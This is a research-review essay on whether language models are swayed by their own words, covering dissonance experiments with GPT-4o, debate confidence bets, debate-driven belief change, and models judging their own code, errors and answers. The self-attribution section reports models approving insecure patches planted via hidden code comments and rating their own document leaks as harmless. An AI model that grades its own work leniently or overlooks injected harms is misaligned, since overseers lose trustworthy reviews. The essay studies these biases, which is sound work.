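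When a user pastes in an essay praising Putin, the model might also infer that the user agrees with it. Lehr and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4o rates Putin more highly later in a chat if the user calls him underrated. The shift in the user condition could therefore come partly from the essay's arguments and partly from a tendency to agree with the user. In that case, writing the essay could still have its own effect on GPT-4o's opinion even if the shifts in the two conditions were equal.

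Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments can't explain the results of Study 2. They object instead to the study's reasoning. In their view, the context window is how a language model works, not a rival explanation that an experiment could reject. Any effect on the output, including the effect of being told "you can freely choose", must come from the text in that window.

I think they are right about this, but it doesn't settle much. Lehr and colleagues had a narrower idea in mind, that praise leads to more praise and criticism to more criticism. If the essays were equivalent, the choice effect counts against that idea. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), Lehr accepts that positive text about Putin would lead to more positive text later, but says this doesn't account for the larger shifts when GPT-4o was given a choice. It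 remains unclear why the wording about choice matters, and its effect need not involve anything like a self.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), the original team rejects the critics' charge that it treated the model as human, because it had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had denied that the results indicate sentience. The team also says that new data "invalidate" the critics' evidence. Data could support the claim of self-persuasion against the criticism by showing that GPT-4o's opinion shifts more after it writes an essay than after a user gives it the same essay. Showing again that choice matters would not be enough, since the critics never tested choice.

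### What the choice wording might do

One possible explanation resembles Bem's self-perception theory. A model trained to continue human text may have learned that people who choose to defend Putin tend to like him more than people who are told to. If so, it could give a more favourable answer after choosing the side itself, just by predicting what a writer who had made that choice would be likely to say next.

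The wording of the order may also have an effect. "I insist" is an odd thing to say to a chatbot, and it might make the essay seem more like an exercise, which would be easier to set aside when the researchers ask for true perceptions. In a pilot run through the programming interface, Lehr and colleagues compared offering a choice with giving the usual order and with saying that the side had been randomly assigned. Choice widened the gap between positive and negative essays by 0.91 compared with the order, but by only 0.52 compared with random assignment. With about 20 chats per condition, that difference could be chance, but it suggests that the insistent wording accounts for part of the apparent effect of choice.

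One result from the same pilot fits poorly with any explanation based on a sense of agency. In a separate branch of each chat, the researchers asked GPT-4o about its choice before it rated Putin. Even in the choice condition, it often replied that it had not had a choice, which was fair given how heavily they had hinted at the essay they wanted. The researchers expected such denials to weaken the choice effect, but it was 0.94, about the same as in the branch without the question. The effect does not seem to have depended on the model describing itself as free.

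The team ran 12 pilots, and the choice effect was unclear in several of them. They chose the final wording partly because it had produced a clearer effect in a pilot, and they say the effect requires "some experimental finesse to elicit". Registering the main study in advance protects it against selective analysis, but not against the team having picked a wording that happens to work.

Another worry is that the model may have learned how these experiments are supposed to turn out. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with other classic experiments, including one by Solomon Asch in which people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the task looked routine, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the right answer. Two Llama models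 hardly conformed in either case.

Lehr and colleagues never named dissonance in their prompts, so Bose's finding doesn't directly apply to their study. But they told GPT-4o that it could choose which essay to write and that one side was short of essays, a procedure they took from published human experiments. GPT-4o may have learned both the procedure and its expected result from those publications. Bose did not test whether such cues produce the effect when dissonance isn't named. One could test this by repeating the Putin study with dissonance named in one version and the procedure disguised in another.

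### Arguments the model did not write

The content effect also appears in other models and on other topics. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five models on 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion. Each question came with three to seven arguments for one side, each a single plain sentence. The models answered every question 50 times, and the study used the majority answer.

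In one condition the prompt simply listed the arguments. In another it also said that the model had already agreed with each of them. The models hadn't written the arguments in either case, but the claimed agreement comes closer to a commitment of their own. When they had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree", they took the side of the arguments on this share of the questions:

| Model | No arguments | Arguments listed | Arguments the model had supposedly agreed with |
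|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 47% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 17% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 57% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 10% | 40% |

A few sentences changed many answers, although most answers still didn't agree with the arguments. The claimed agreement increased the effect in three models, made little difference in Llama 3.3 70B and sharply reduced the effect in Mistral 7B. When the models answered "yes" or "no" instead, the claim increased the effect in only one of the five, by a single question. A general drive to stay consistent with earlier statements should have produced a more regular pattern. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that a supposed personal commitment works best when the answer is also in the first person, but the Mistral 7B result doesn't fit this explanation.

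To check whether the arguments themselves mattered, Cisneros-Velarde swapped them for arguments about other questions. With arguments from another question in the same category, gpt-oss-120b lost 50 of the 53 percentage points it had gained in the last column, while Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B lost nothing. The gains of these two models did shrink when the arguments came from a different category. The paper's summary that any switch reduces the effect therefore holds for the larger models but not fully for the two smallest, which may have responded more to the general direction of the text than to the reasons in it.

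### What the comparison with people is worth

Lehr and colleagues regard the choice effect as the humanlike part of their results. They call the shift without choice atypical of people and suggest that it may come from the context window. Vaidis and colleagues' replication is evidence for the opposite view, that GPT-4o resembles people in shifting without choice and differs from them in shifting more when given a choice.

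Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the replication's main critics, also co-wrote the GPT-4o study. Even if he is right about the replication, GPT-4o's behavior matched the textbook account of how people behave, and it could have learned that account from textbooks.

Not all models show this match either. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 2 to simulate participants with invented biographies in several classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. On its own, the model showed no attitude change in any of them. Attitudes changed only when the researchers added steps that followed a psychological theory, such as looking for a conflict between beliefs and choosing a way to resolve it. Even then, they had to adjust the simulations by hand.

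The Gemma 2 result counts against the suggestion by Lehr and colleagues that language is enough to pass the tendency on to a model, since Gemma 2 also learned from human text. It isn't a failed replication of the Putin study, because telling a short lie while playing a character is very different from writing a 600-word essay.

Bose, Cisneros-Velarde, and Matyas and colleagues all published in 2026 but tested models released in 2025 or earlier. Their results may not hold for newer models, or even later versions of the same models. Lehr and colleagues found a clear choice effect in their first two pilots but not in the next two, and suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in between.

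## Models that argue a side in a debate

GPT-4o had no opponent when it wrote its essays about Putin, but in a debate the context window also contains an opponent's arguments. If writing arguments has an effect of its own on a model, it should pull the model towards the side it argues, even when there is plenty of text for the other side. Two experiments from 2025 seem to disagree about whether this happens. In one, models grew steadily more certain that they were winning. In the other, models that defended their own view often ended up adopting their opponent's.

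### Betting on their own speeches

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models available in early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. The motions were six policy proposals, such as capping any one person's voting rights in a large social media company at 15%. Each model received a side and wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

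Each side wrote its opening speech without seeing the other's. In later rounds, each could read everything from earlier rounds but not its opponent's current speech. A model therefore placed its first bet before reading anything from its opponent, and its last bet after writing three speeches and reading two of its opponent's.

The researchers also ran three versions in which each model debated a copy of itself. In all three, they told the model in the prompt that its opponent was equally competent. In one version, they also told it that it had exactly a 50% chance of winning, and in another, they showed each side the other's bets.

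| Opponent | Bet after opening | Bet after rebuttal | Bet after closing | Both sides above 75 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% of debates |
| An identical copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| An identical copy, with the chance given as 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| An identical copy, with public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. When different models debated, their final bets added up to 167 on average. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a chance above 75%. That is true, but both sides could still have good reasons to bet high in a single debate, since each had just written a speech the other hadn't read. Across all debates, though, half of the debaters win, so well-calibrated bets would average 50 after every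 round. The models' bets started above 50 on average and then rose, which is the kind of predictable change that the martingale property rules out.

Models differed a lot in how much their bets changed. Against other models, Google's Gemma 3 27B went from 67.5 to 88.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash slipped from 65.4 to 64.0. In the version that told models their chance of winning was 50%, o3-mini and QwQ-32B finished where they started. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max started at 36.3 and 43.3 and rose by about 18 points each. Those two models account for half of the average rise in that version, and much of their rise corrected bets that had been too low. Still, the average bet ended at 57.1, even though the models had been told the correct figure was 50%.

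### What the bets measure

The models bet on whether they would win, and a debater can expect to win while thinking the other side is right. Prasad and Nguyen never asked the models what they thought of the motions, so the rise in the bets is not evidence that the models came to believe what they argued.

But the models had also argued that they were winning. The rebuttal had to include passages on "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and the closing speech had to give a clear reason to vote for the model's side. The opening speech only had to make the case for or against the motion. So from the second round on, each model wrote that it was ahead and immediately afterwards gave its odds of winning. This may be enough to explain the rise, in the same way that praise of Putin led to higher ratings of Putin. The amount of text on each side doesn't explain it, because the share of speeches the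 model had seen that were its own fell from all of them to three out of five.

The order of the speeches may have raised the bets too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that a model acting as judge usually favoured the debater who spoke second in each round. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the latest speech a model had seen when it bet was always its own. A preference for the last word would inflate every bet, including those of a model that had no special regard for its own text. It would explain why the bets were high better than why they rose. (The second speaker in Carro and colleagues' debates could also reply to the first, so the last word wasn't the only advantage.)

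There is also a problem with the betting rules. Prasad and Nguyen describe them in the instructions for a model that later checked the bets: each debater starts with 100 tokens, the winner receives both bets, and the loser loses what it bet. Let p be a debater's chance of winning, b its bet and c its opponent's bet. If the winner gets its own bet back and takes the other's, the expected gain is:

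p × c − (1 − p) × b

A larger b always makes this smaller, so the best bet is zero. If the winner instead gains both amounts on top of its own tokens, the expected gain is:

(2p − 1) × b + p × c

Now anyone with a chance above 50% should bet everything. Under neither reading does it pay to bet 60 when the chance is 60%.

Some models did bet strategically. One wrote that the debate was very close but that it would bet slightly above 50 to show confidence. Another wrote that its copy would bet a lot, so it should bet the maximum. These cases seem to have been a minority. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked the bets against the models' private reasoning, rated 94% of them as matching when different models debated and 86% when a model debated its copy.

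Changing the prompt made more difference. Prasad and Nguyen told models debating copies of themselves to think through why they would win and why their opponent could. Bets then rose by 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1, compared with 11 points without this instruction. Telling the models that their opponent was highly skilled reduced the rise to 6.7 points. The first result fits the "biased scanning" explanation from the human experiments, since the new prompt made the models look for reasons on both sides. It also suggests that writing the speeches does not inevitably raise the bets.

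The experiment's biggest gap is that the models didn't bet before writing their opening speeches, so we can't tell whether writing them changed the models' confidence. The first bets, made after those speeches, averaged 72.9. If the average would have been 60 beforehand, writing the speeches added about 13 points, more than the two later rounds together, but if it would already have been about 73, writing them added nothing.

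The version with the 50% statement doesn't fill this gap, because its opening bets averaged exactly 50 and the models may have just repeated the number in the prompt. Prasad and Nguyen say the public-bet version left that statement out, but the prompt in their appendix includes it. If the appendix is right, models that read the same statement opened at 63.5 when their bets were public, so the statement did not reliably keep their estimates at 50.

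### Ten rounds against an opposing view

Geng and colleagues asked the models about the issue itself, both before and after the discussion. Two models from different families discussed each case for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each case three times. They used 30 moral dilemmas based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. They also used 30 requests that raised safety concerns, choosing ones that one model accepted and the other refused.

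According to the prompt in the appendix, each model's opponent "will start with an opposing view compared to yours", and the model may argue "for why your view is correct", so each model defended the answer it already favoured. Each model then had to choose between the same two answers again, so switching meant adopting the opponent's answer. GPT-5 switched in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%.

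If self-persuasion had dominated, the models would have become more attached to their original answers. A choice between two answers can't show this, because a model that becomes more certain gives the same answer again. Geng and colleagues therefore also used a scale from 0 to 100 and counted movement away from the starting view as positive. On average, GPT-5 moved 29.2 points away and Claude 4 Sonnet moved 19.1.

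These figures probably overstate the effect of the discussion. A model that starts at 90 can move only 10 points further in its own direction but 90 points in the other, so random variation alone would tend to look like persuasion. The experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison. In the 39-laboratory replication with people, the neutral essay group showed almost half as much change as the other groups.

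The difference between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet is also hard to interpret, because the two seem to have debated each other. GPT-5 may be easy to persuade, or Claude may be persuasive. Geng and colleagues point out that Claude often refused the safety requests and was then more likely to convince the other model that a request might be harmful. A model that changes its answer after being told of a real danger is not obviously making a mistake.

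The experiment also includes a second set of conversations in which only one model had instructions to change the other's mind, using one of five techniques such as giving information or appealing to empathy. If defending a view makes a model hold it more firmly, models should switch views less often after a two-sided debate than after this one-sided persuasion.

| Model | Switched answer after debate | Switched answer after persuasion, by technique | Changed behaviour after debate | Switched answer after research | Changed behaviour after research |
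|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 60.8–72.7% | 40.6% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 15.1–29.3% | 40.0% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 24.4% | 22.8–24.4% | 17.8% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8–42.2% | 23.9% | 10.1% | 8.1% |

Only GPT-5 fits this prediction. Claude 4 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120B switched about as often after debate as after persuasion, and DeepSeek V3.1 switched slightly more often after debate. Even GPT-5's difference disappears on the 0 to 100 scale, where it moved 29.2 points after debate and between 27.0 and 35.6 after persuasion. These results are evidence against the idea that arguing for its own side strongly protects a model from changing its view, but only weak evidence, because the opponent's instructions also differed and a model being persuaded still writes replies, which may defend its view.

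### Answers and actions

Stated beliefs and behaviour changed by different amounts. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour changed in 40.0% of cases and its stated answer in 24.9%, while GPT-5's behaviour changed in 40.6% and its stated answer in 54.7%. Across conversations of different lengths, stated answers tended to change within the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer.

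Some of this mismatch may come from how Geng and colleagues measured behaviour. In one example, the model played a city official who had to decide whether artists could hold a loud performance without all their permits. It allowed the event under strict conditions. GPT-5-mini had to classify this answer as for or against the performance, and chose "for". With compromises like this, a small change in the conditions could flip the classification.

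For political topics, the researchers gave models software tools. In their immigration example, the model works at a border checkpoint and can approve or deny an application. It turned away an applicant with missing documents, and GPT-5-mini classified this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official can reject an incomplete application and still oppose stricter controls. The behavioural results show that the changes extend beyond answers to direct questions, but they only roughly indicate what a model would do in a real job.

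The smallest changes in stated belief came from research, where a model looked up a political book or document online and wrote a report on it. GPT-5 switched its answer on only 1.7% of political questions after research, compared with 13.5% after reading long texts directly. Geng and colleagues suggest that the research tool collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole works. The model also wrote more of the remaining text itself, but this evidently wasn't enough to make research more persuasive than reading. A report summarises a book and doesn't have to defend it, so this doesn't test the effect of arguing for a side. We also can't compare these percentages directly with those for debate, because the debates were about moral and safety questions.

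### Surer of winning, but willing to switch

The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they asked about different things. In the notation used earlier, Geng and colleagues measured p(y | x, c), the chance that a model gives a certain answer to the question itself. Prasad and Nguyen asked for something closer to p(win | c), the chance that a judge will prefer the model's speeches. A debater for the car ban could raise its estimate of winning from 70% to 80% because its opponent missed an obvious reply, while its own support for the ban fell from 60% to 45% because the opponent's figures on bus services were convincing. (These numbers are invented.)

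The tasks also encouraged different behaviour. Prasad and Nguyen told their models that they were in a contest and that judges would penalise contradictions and unanswered points. Geng and colleagues asked two models to discuss "how to best respond to a user query", which gives a model a good reason to accept a better answer. A model that concedes halfway through will also write its remaining turns in support of its opponent's view. If a model's own words influence it, those turns could push it further towards that view.

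Models can also stay confident after changing their minds. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. When one persuaded the other, the persuaded model usually became considerably more confident, while a model that kept its answer lost no confidence. High confidence therefore doesn't mean that a model will resist the next argument.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, although it comes from judges rather than debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the average confidence of model judges stayed between 84 and 89 while their accuracy rose after a debate and fell again after they discussed it. Judges that started from mistaken beliefs reported confidence above 84 while getting fewer than a third of the answers right. Because reported confidence tracks accuracy so poorly, we can learn little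 from a rise in a model's bets about how firmly it holds a view.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the model's own words. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, every bet after the first followed both a new speech by the model and a new one from its opponent. Six AI judges did rate the debates between different models, but only once they were finished, so there are no outside odds to set beside the bets in each round. Prasad and Nguyen didn't base their main findings on these verdicts either, because the judges were unanimous in only 38% of debates and the side opposing the motion won 72% of them. In Geng and colleagues' debates, the two sides pulled in opposite directions, at least until one of them conceded. If the effects simply add up:

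observed shift = pull of the opponent's text − pull of the model's own text

GPT-5's 29-point shift could mean that its opponent's text moved it 29 points and its own text had no effect, or that its opponent's text moved it 49 points and its own moved it 20 in the opposite direction. The effect of its own text would also combine the effect of the content with any effect of having written it.

*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) comes closer to separating these two. It reports that debating models treat an answer differently depending on whether it's labelled as their own or another model's. Some cling to their own answer, while others give too much weight to the other model's, which would be the opposite of self-persuasion. The paper proposes removing the labels so that models aren't told who made each argument, though a model may still respond to its own style.

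### Beliefs measured before choosing sides

Carro and colleagues measured the baseline missing from the betting experiment. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions without a clear right answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times and then a reworded version. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers.

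In some of the debates, a model then read a description of the judge and chose which side to argue. The researchers had written the description so that the judge would seem likely to disagree with the model. In a case about breaking the law for revenge, for instance, the judge might be a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. The models often chose the side the judge seemed to prefer, but without a description they rarely argued against their own view. They had heard no new argument about the question, so they were responding to the audience rather than to evidence. This also shows that a model with a free choice doesn't necessarily pick the side it favours.

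Models won more often when they argued for the view they held beforehand. But GPT-5 also compared arguments by the same model for both sides, without being told which side the model favoured. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they question how far this applies to AI.

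A simpler explanation for the wins may be that the judge tended to share the debaters' views, which would let them win more often on their preferred side even with weaker arguments. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and didn't play the character in the description. When both sides wrote at the same time, it chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever model was defending it.

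In these simultaneous debates, every model argued both sides of each question. This is very close to the coin test, but with an opponent. The researchers didn't ask for the model's view again at the end, so they couldn't compare its answers after arguing for each side. The study therefore shows how a model's prior view affects its arguing, but not whether arguing affects its view.

### Evidence or pressure

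A model might change its answer because of a good argument, because its opponent insists, or because it gets another chance to think. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tries to separate these cases using multiple-choice questions from a knowledge test. It counts 1,923 cases of reconsideration, 960 cases of conformity, in which a model adopted another's answer after seeing only that answer, and 487 cases in which the other model's reasoning alone changed its answer. A change counted as conformity only if the model had kept its original answer when it first reflected by itself.

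Reconsideration was the largest group, so Geng and colleagues' figures may include some switches that GPT-5 would have made without an opponent if simply asked to think again. Moral dilemmas differ from knowledge questions, so the proportions may not carry over. Initial confidence was also a poor predictor of the outcome, averaging 96.4% before a reconsideration, 96.7% before conformity and 97.4% when the model kept its answer.

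To test the role of relevant content in their reading experiment, Geng and colleagues identified the sentences in three conservative texts that were most closely related to each of ten political topics. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the full texts, and still did so after the researchers blacked out the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information. But the ten most relevant sentences by themselves changed 77% of answers, so either framing or specific information seems to be enough for Grok 4. The result with the blacked-out texts resembles Cisneros-Velarde's finding that two small models responded to arguments about a different question.

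Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, propose a direct way to compare evidence with pressure, although they apply it to a user's beliefs and not the model's own. Their benchmark contains 2,400 simulated conversation histories with a user whose opinions sometimes change. In some sessions the user receives new evidence, while others contain only conversation that might nudge the user towards another view. The tested model reads the transcript and estimates what the user now believes.

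Their Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of sessions with new evidence in which a model makes a sizeable change to its estimate, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. For example, a model that made such changes in 75% of sessions with evidence and 12% of those without would score 0.63. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this score when it could also retrieve earlier sessions. GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B scored 0.19. All of these models reacted more to evidence than to conversational pressure, but to very different degrees.

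The benchmark's score for resisting drift also doesn't work as intended. It compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the user's belief really moved. In sessions without evidence, the user's belief is supposed to stay the same, so there is no direction to compare, and the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does. If the annotators recorded a small change, a model that follows it correctly gets a lower score. The models in the test only read finished transcripts and could not have influenced anyone, yet Myakala and colleagues also conclude that current models already shift users' beliefs.

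Researchers could adapt the Evidence Sensitivity Index to a model's own beliefs by comparing how often the model changes its answer when an opponent presents new facts with how often it does so when the opponent just repeats a position. Geng and colleagues' debates don't allow this comparison because the debaters could mix facts, appeals and repetition in every turn.

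## How models judge their own answers and actions

The effect of authorship is easier to isolate when a model judges a piece of text directly than in a debate, where its own arguments are mixed with its opponent's. The experimenter can keep every word the same and change only whose work the text appears to be. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Attribution Bias* with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly using computer code and actions taken through software tools.

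In the baseline, the model rated the work after seeing it in a user's message in a fresh context. In the previous-turn version, the same work appeared in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn version, the model produced the work and rated it in a single response.

### Working and failing patches

In the code-correctness test, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong. Each project's own tests then showed which patches worked.

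Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

In the baseline, the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order (a score of 0.99). This rose to about 11 in 100 when the model rated its patch in the same turn as writing it (0.89), and about 8 in 100 when it did so in the next turn (0.92).

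AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. If every patch had gained two points, the ranking would have stayed the same, and so would AUROC. Working patches may have had less room to rise, since they were presumably near the top of the scale already, but the reviewer still became worse at telling them apart from failing ones.

The bias also affected decisions about safety. In one test, the code contained hidden comments meant to make the model write an insecure patch, and the researchers kept only the patches where this worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own. In another test, a model could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite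 direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

Stating who wrote a patch made little difference to how a model rated it. When the patch stayed in the user's message, a model's average rating typically varied by less than half a point between prompts that credited the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody.

Putting a patch in the assistant's turn also often had little effect if another model had written it. In the code correctness test, AUROC stayed at 0.99 for such patches. The bias was strongest when the patch was in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it. Since a model has no separate memory of writing a text, it must be responding to something in the patch, such as its style, which fits G. and Lindsey's results.

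The AUROC figures for other models' patches are hard to interpret because the paper describes the reviewer inconsistently. In one passage, Claude Sonnet 4 is the reviewer throughout. In another, GPT-5 reviews its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 reviews GPT-5's. If the second is right, the figures for a model's own patches and for another model's patches come from different reviewers. But the models also rated each other's work in a larger set of comparisons, and there too the bias was strongest when author and reviewer were the same.

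Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Reviewing the code in a fresh context, as in the baseline, is a more promising safeguard.

### Preferring one's own style

Self-preference is a different bias, in which a model acting as judge favours its own text over someone else's. Because the texts differ, the judge may be right that its own is better. It may also favour familiar text. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text whose wording they find predictable. A model's own text is predictable to it, but a judge like this would also favour similar text by another writer.

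Familiarity alone can't explain why a model rates the same patch differently in two positions, because the wording is equally familiar in both. Khullar and colleagues conclude that this rules out explanations based on stylistic preference. That seems too strong, because the bias mostly disappeared when the patches came from other models. A familiar style may lead the model to treat a patch in its own turn as its own work.

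### The same mistake in two places

A model can also go easy on itself by failing to correct a mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The tasks ranged from trivial questions to mathematics problems with several steps. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

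blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. A hypothetical model that gets 80% of answers right when the error is in the user's turn and 28% when it is in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28 / 0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot of 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

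The models were often capable of fixing the error, since adding the word "Wait" after it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because the examples used to train chat models typically contain polished answers with no corrections. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, which often correct themselves, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

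Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they did better when the error was in their own turn. This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' result on reasoning, because they varied how much room a single model had to reason and asked it for a rating, whereas Tsui compared models with different training and let them continue the answer.

The test changes not only who appears to have written the error but also whether the model has to reply. In one example, the model's answer to 1 + 1 begins "The answer is 3", and the model then ends its turn. When the user writes the same thing, the model has to reply, so it has a natural opportunity to correct the error. Tsui accepts that the experiment can't separate the effect of whose turn contains the error from the effect of where that turn ends, and limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship".

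In a follow-up experiment, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished errors in the model's turn from errors in the user's message. Shifting this activity towards the user pattern made two small models correct more of the errors in their own turns. At the strongest setting, Llama 3.1 8B occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting an error, as if it were replying to a user.

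The blind spot is weak evidence of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8% of them. Some of those catches may just reflect a second attempt, because the test included only errors that the models had missed the first time.

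### Sticking with a first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues gave models a second chance to answer a question. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the question and let the model change its answer. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

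The second prompt also mentioned a fictional adviser, described as another language model with an accuracy between 50 and 100%. Its advice matched Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out.

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average overconfidence with the advice blanked out | 0 points | 21 points |
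| Changed answer when the prompt credited the first answer to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its first answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, so its confidence should not have risen on average. Yet when that answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma always kept it and was far too confident.

The first three rows can't show whether the effect comes from the answer's content or its authorship, because hiding the answer removes both. The last row separates them, because the effect disappeared when the prompt said that another model of similar size had given the first answer. If anything, Gemma should have given that answer more weight, since another model's opinion, unlike its own earlier answer, can contain new information.

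In a separate test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it had been replaced, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. A visible answer makes a model more reluctant to change its mind, but the model can still correct a clear mistake.

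### Too much weight on criticism

Although Gemma tended to stick to its visible answers, it also overreacted when the adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues compared its change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. The correct new confidence in b is:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

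Confidence should therefore fall by 17 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's reaction to opposing advice was on average 2.58 times as large as it should have been. In this example, confidence would fall by about 43 points, to 37%, and the model would switch to a. With its first answer visible, the ratio was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

Gemma followed advice even when the adviser was right only half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than a coin flip. When this adviser disagreed with Gemma's first answer and that answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

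The model reacted almost correctly to advice that agreed with it, with a ratio of 1.1. A general tendency to please the adviser would presumably have inflated its reaction to agreement as well as to criticism. Kumaran and colleagues instead propose two separate biases: the model favours its own visible answer, and it gives criticism too much weight. The same model can therefore seem unwilling to change its answer until someone objects, and then change it too easily.

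### Confidence in a single letter

Gemma's answers were single letters, so it couldn't have recognised them by their style. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also used single letters. They placed each of the four options for a multiple-choice question in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

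Across six open models, confidence in an answer was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The experiment used all four answer options, so the models also became more confident in answers they wouldn't have chosen. If they were mainly trying to agree with the user, they should have been more confident when the answer was in the user's turn.

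The questions also differed in wording, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the turn and how much from the word "your". Either would be an effect of apparent authorship, but a user would find the effect of the turn harder to notice.

A rise in stated confidence may also reflect a greater readiness to commit to an answer, rather than a stronger belief that it is true. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence a model expresses in words mostly reflects this readiness. This fits the finding that verbal ratings rose the most, but it can't explain all of the results, because the probability that the models gave to the word "true" when asked whether an answer was correct also rose, by 16 points.

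### When the prompt says "your"

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied opinions instead of facts. They asked eight models to rate their position on 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7. They then picked a position the model had not favoured and presented it, without any argument, as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. A model counted as adopting this position if it then assigned the position a higher probability than its original favourite.

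| Model | Credited to the model itself | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
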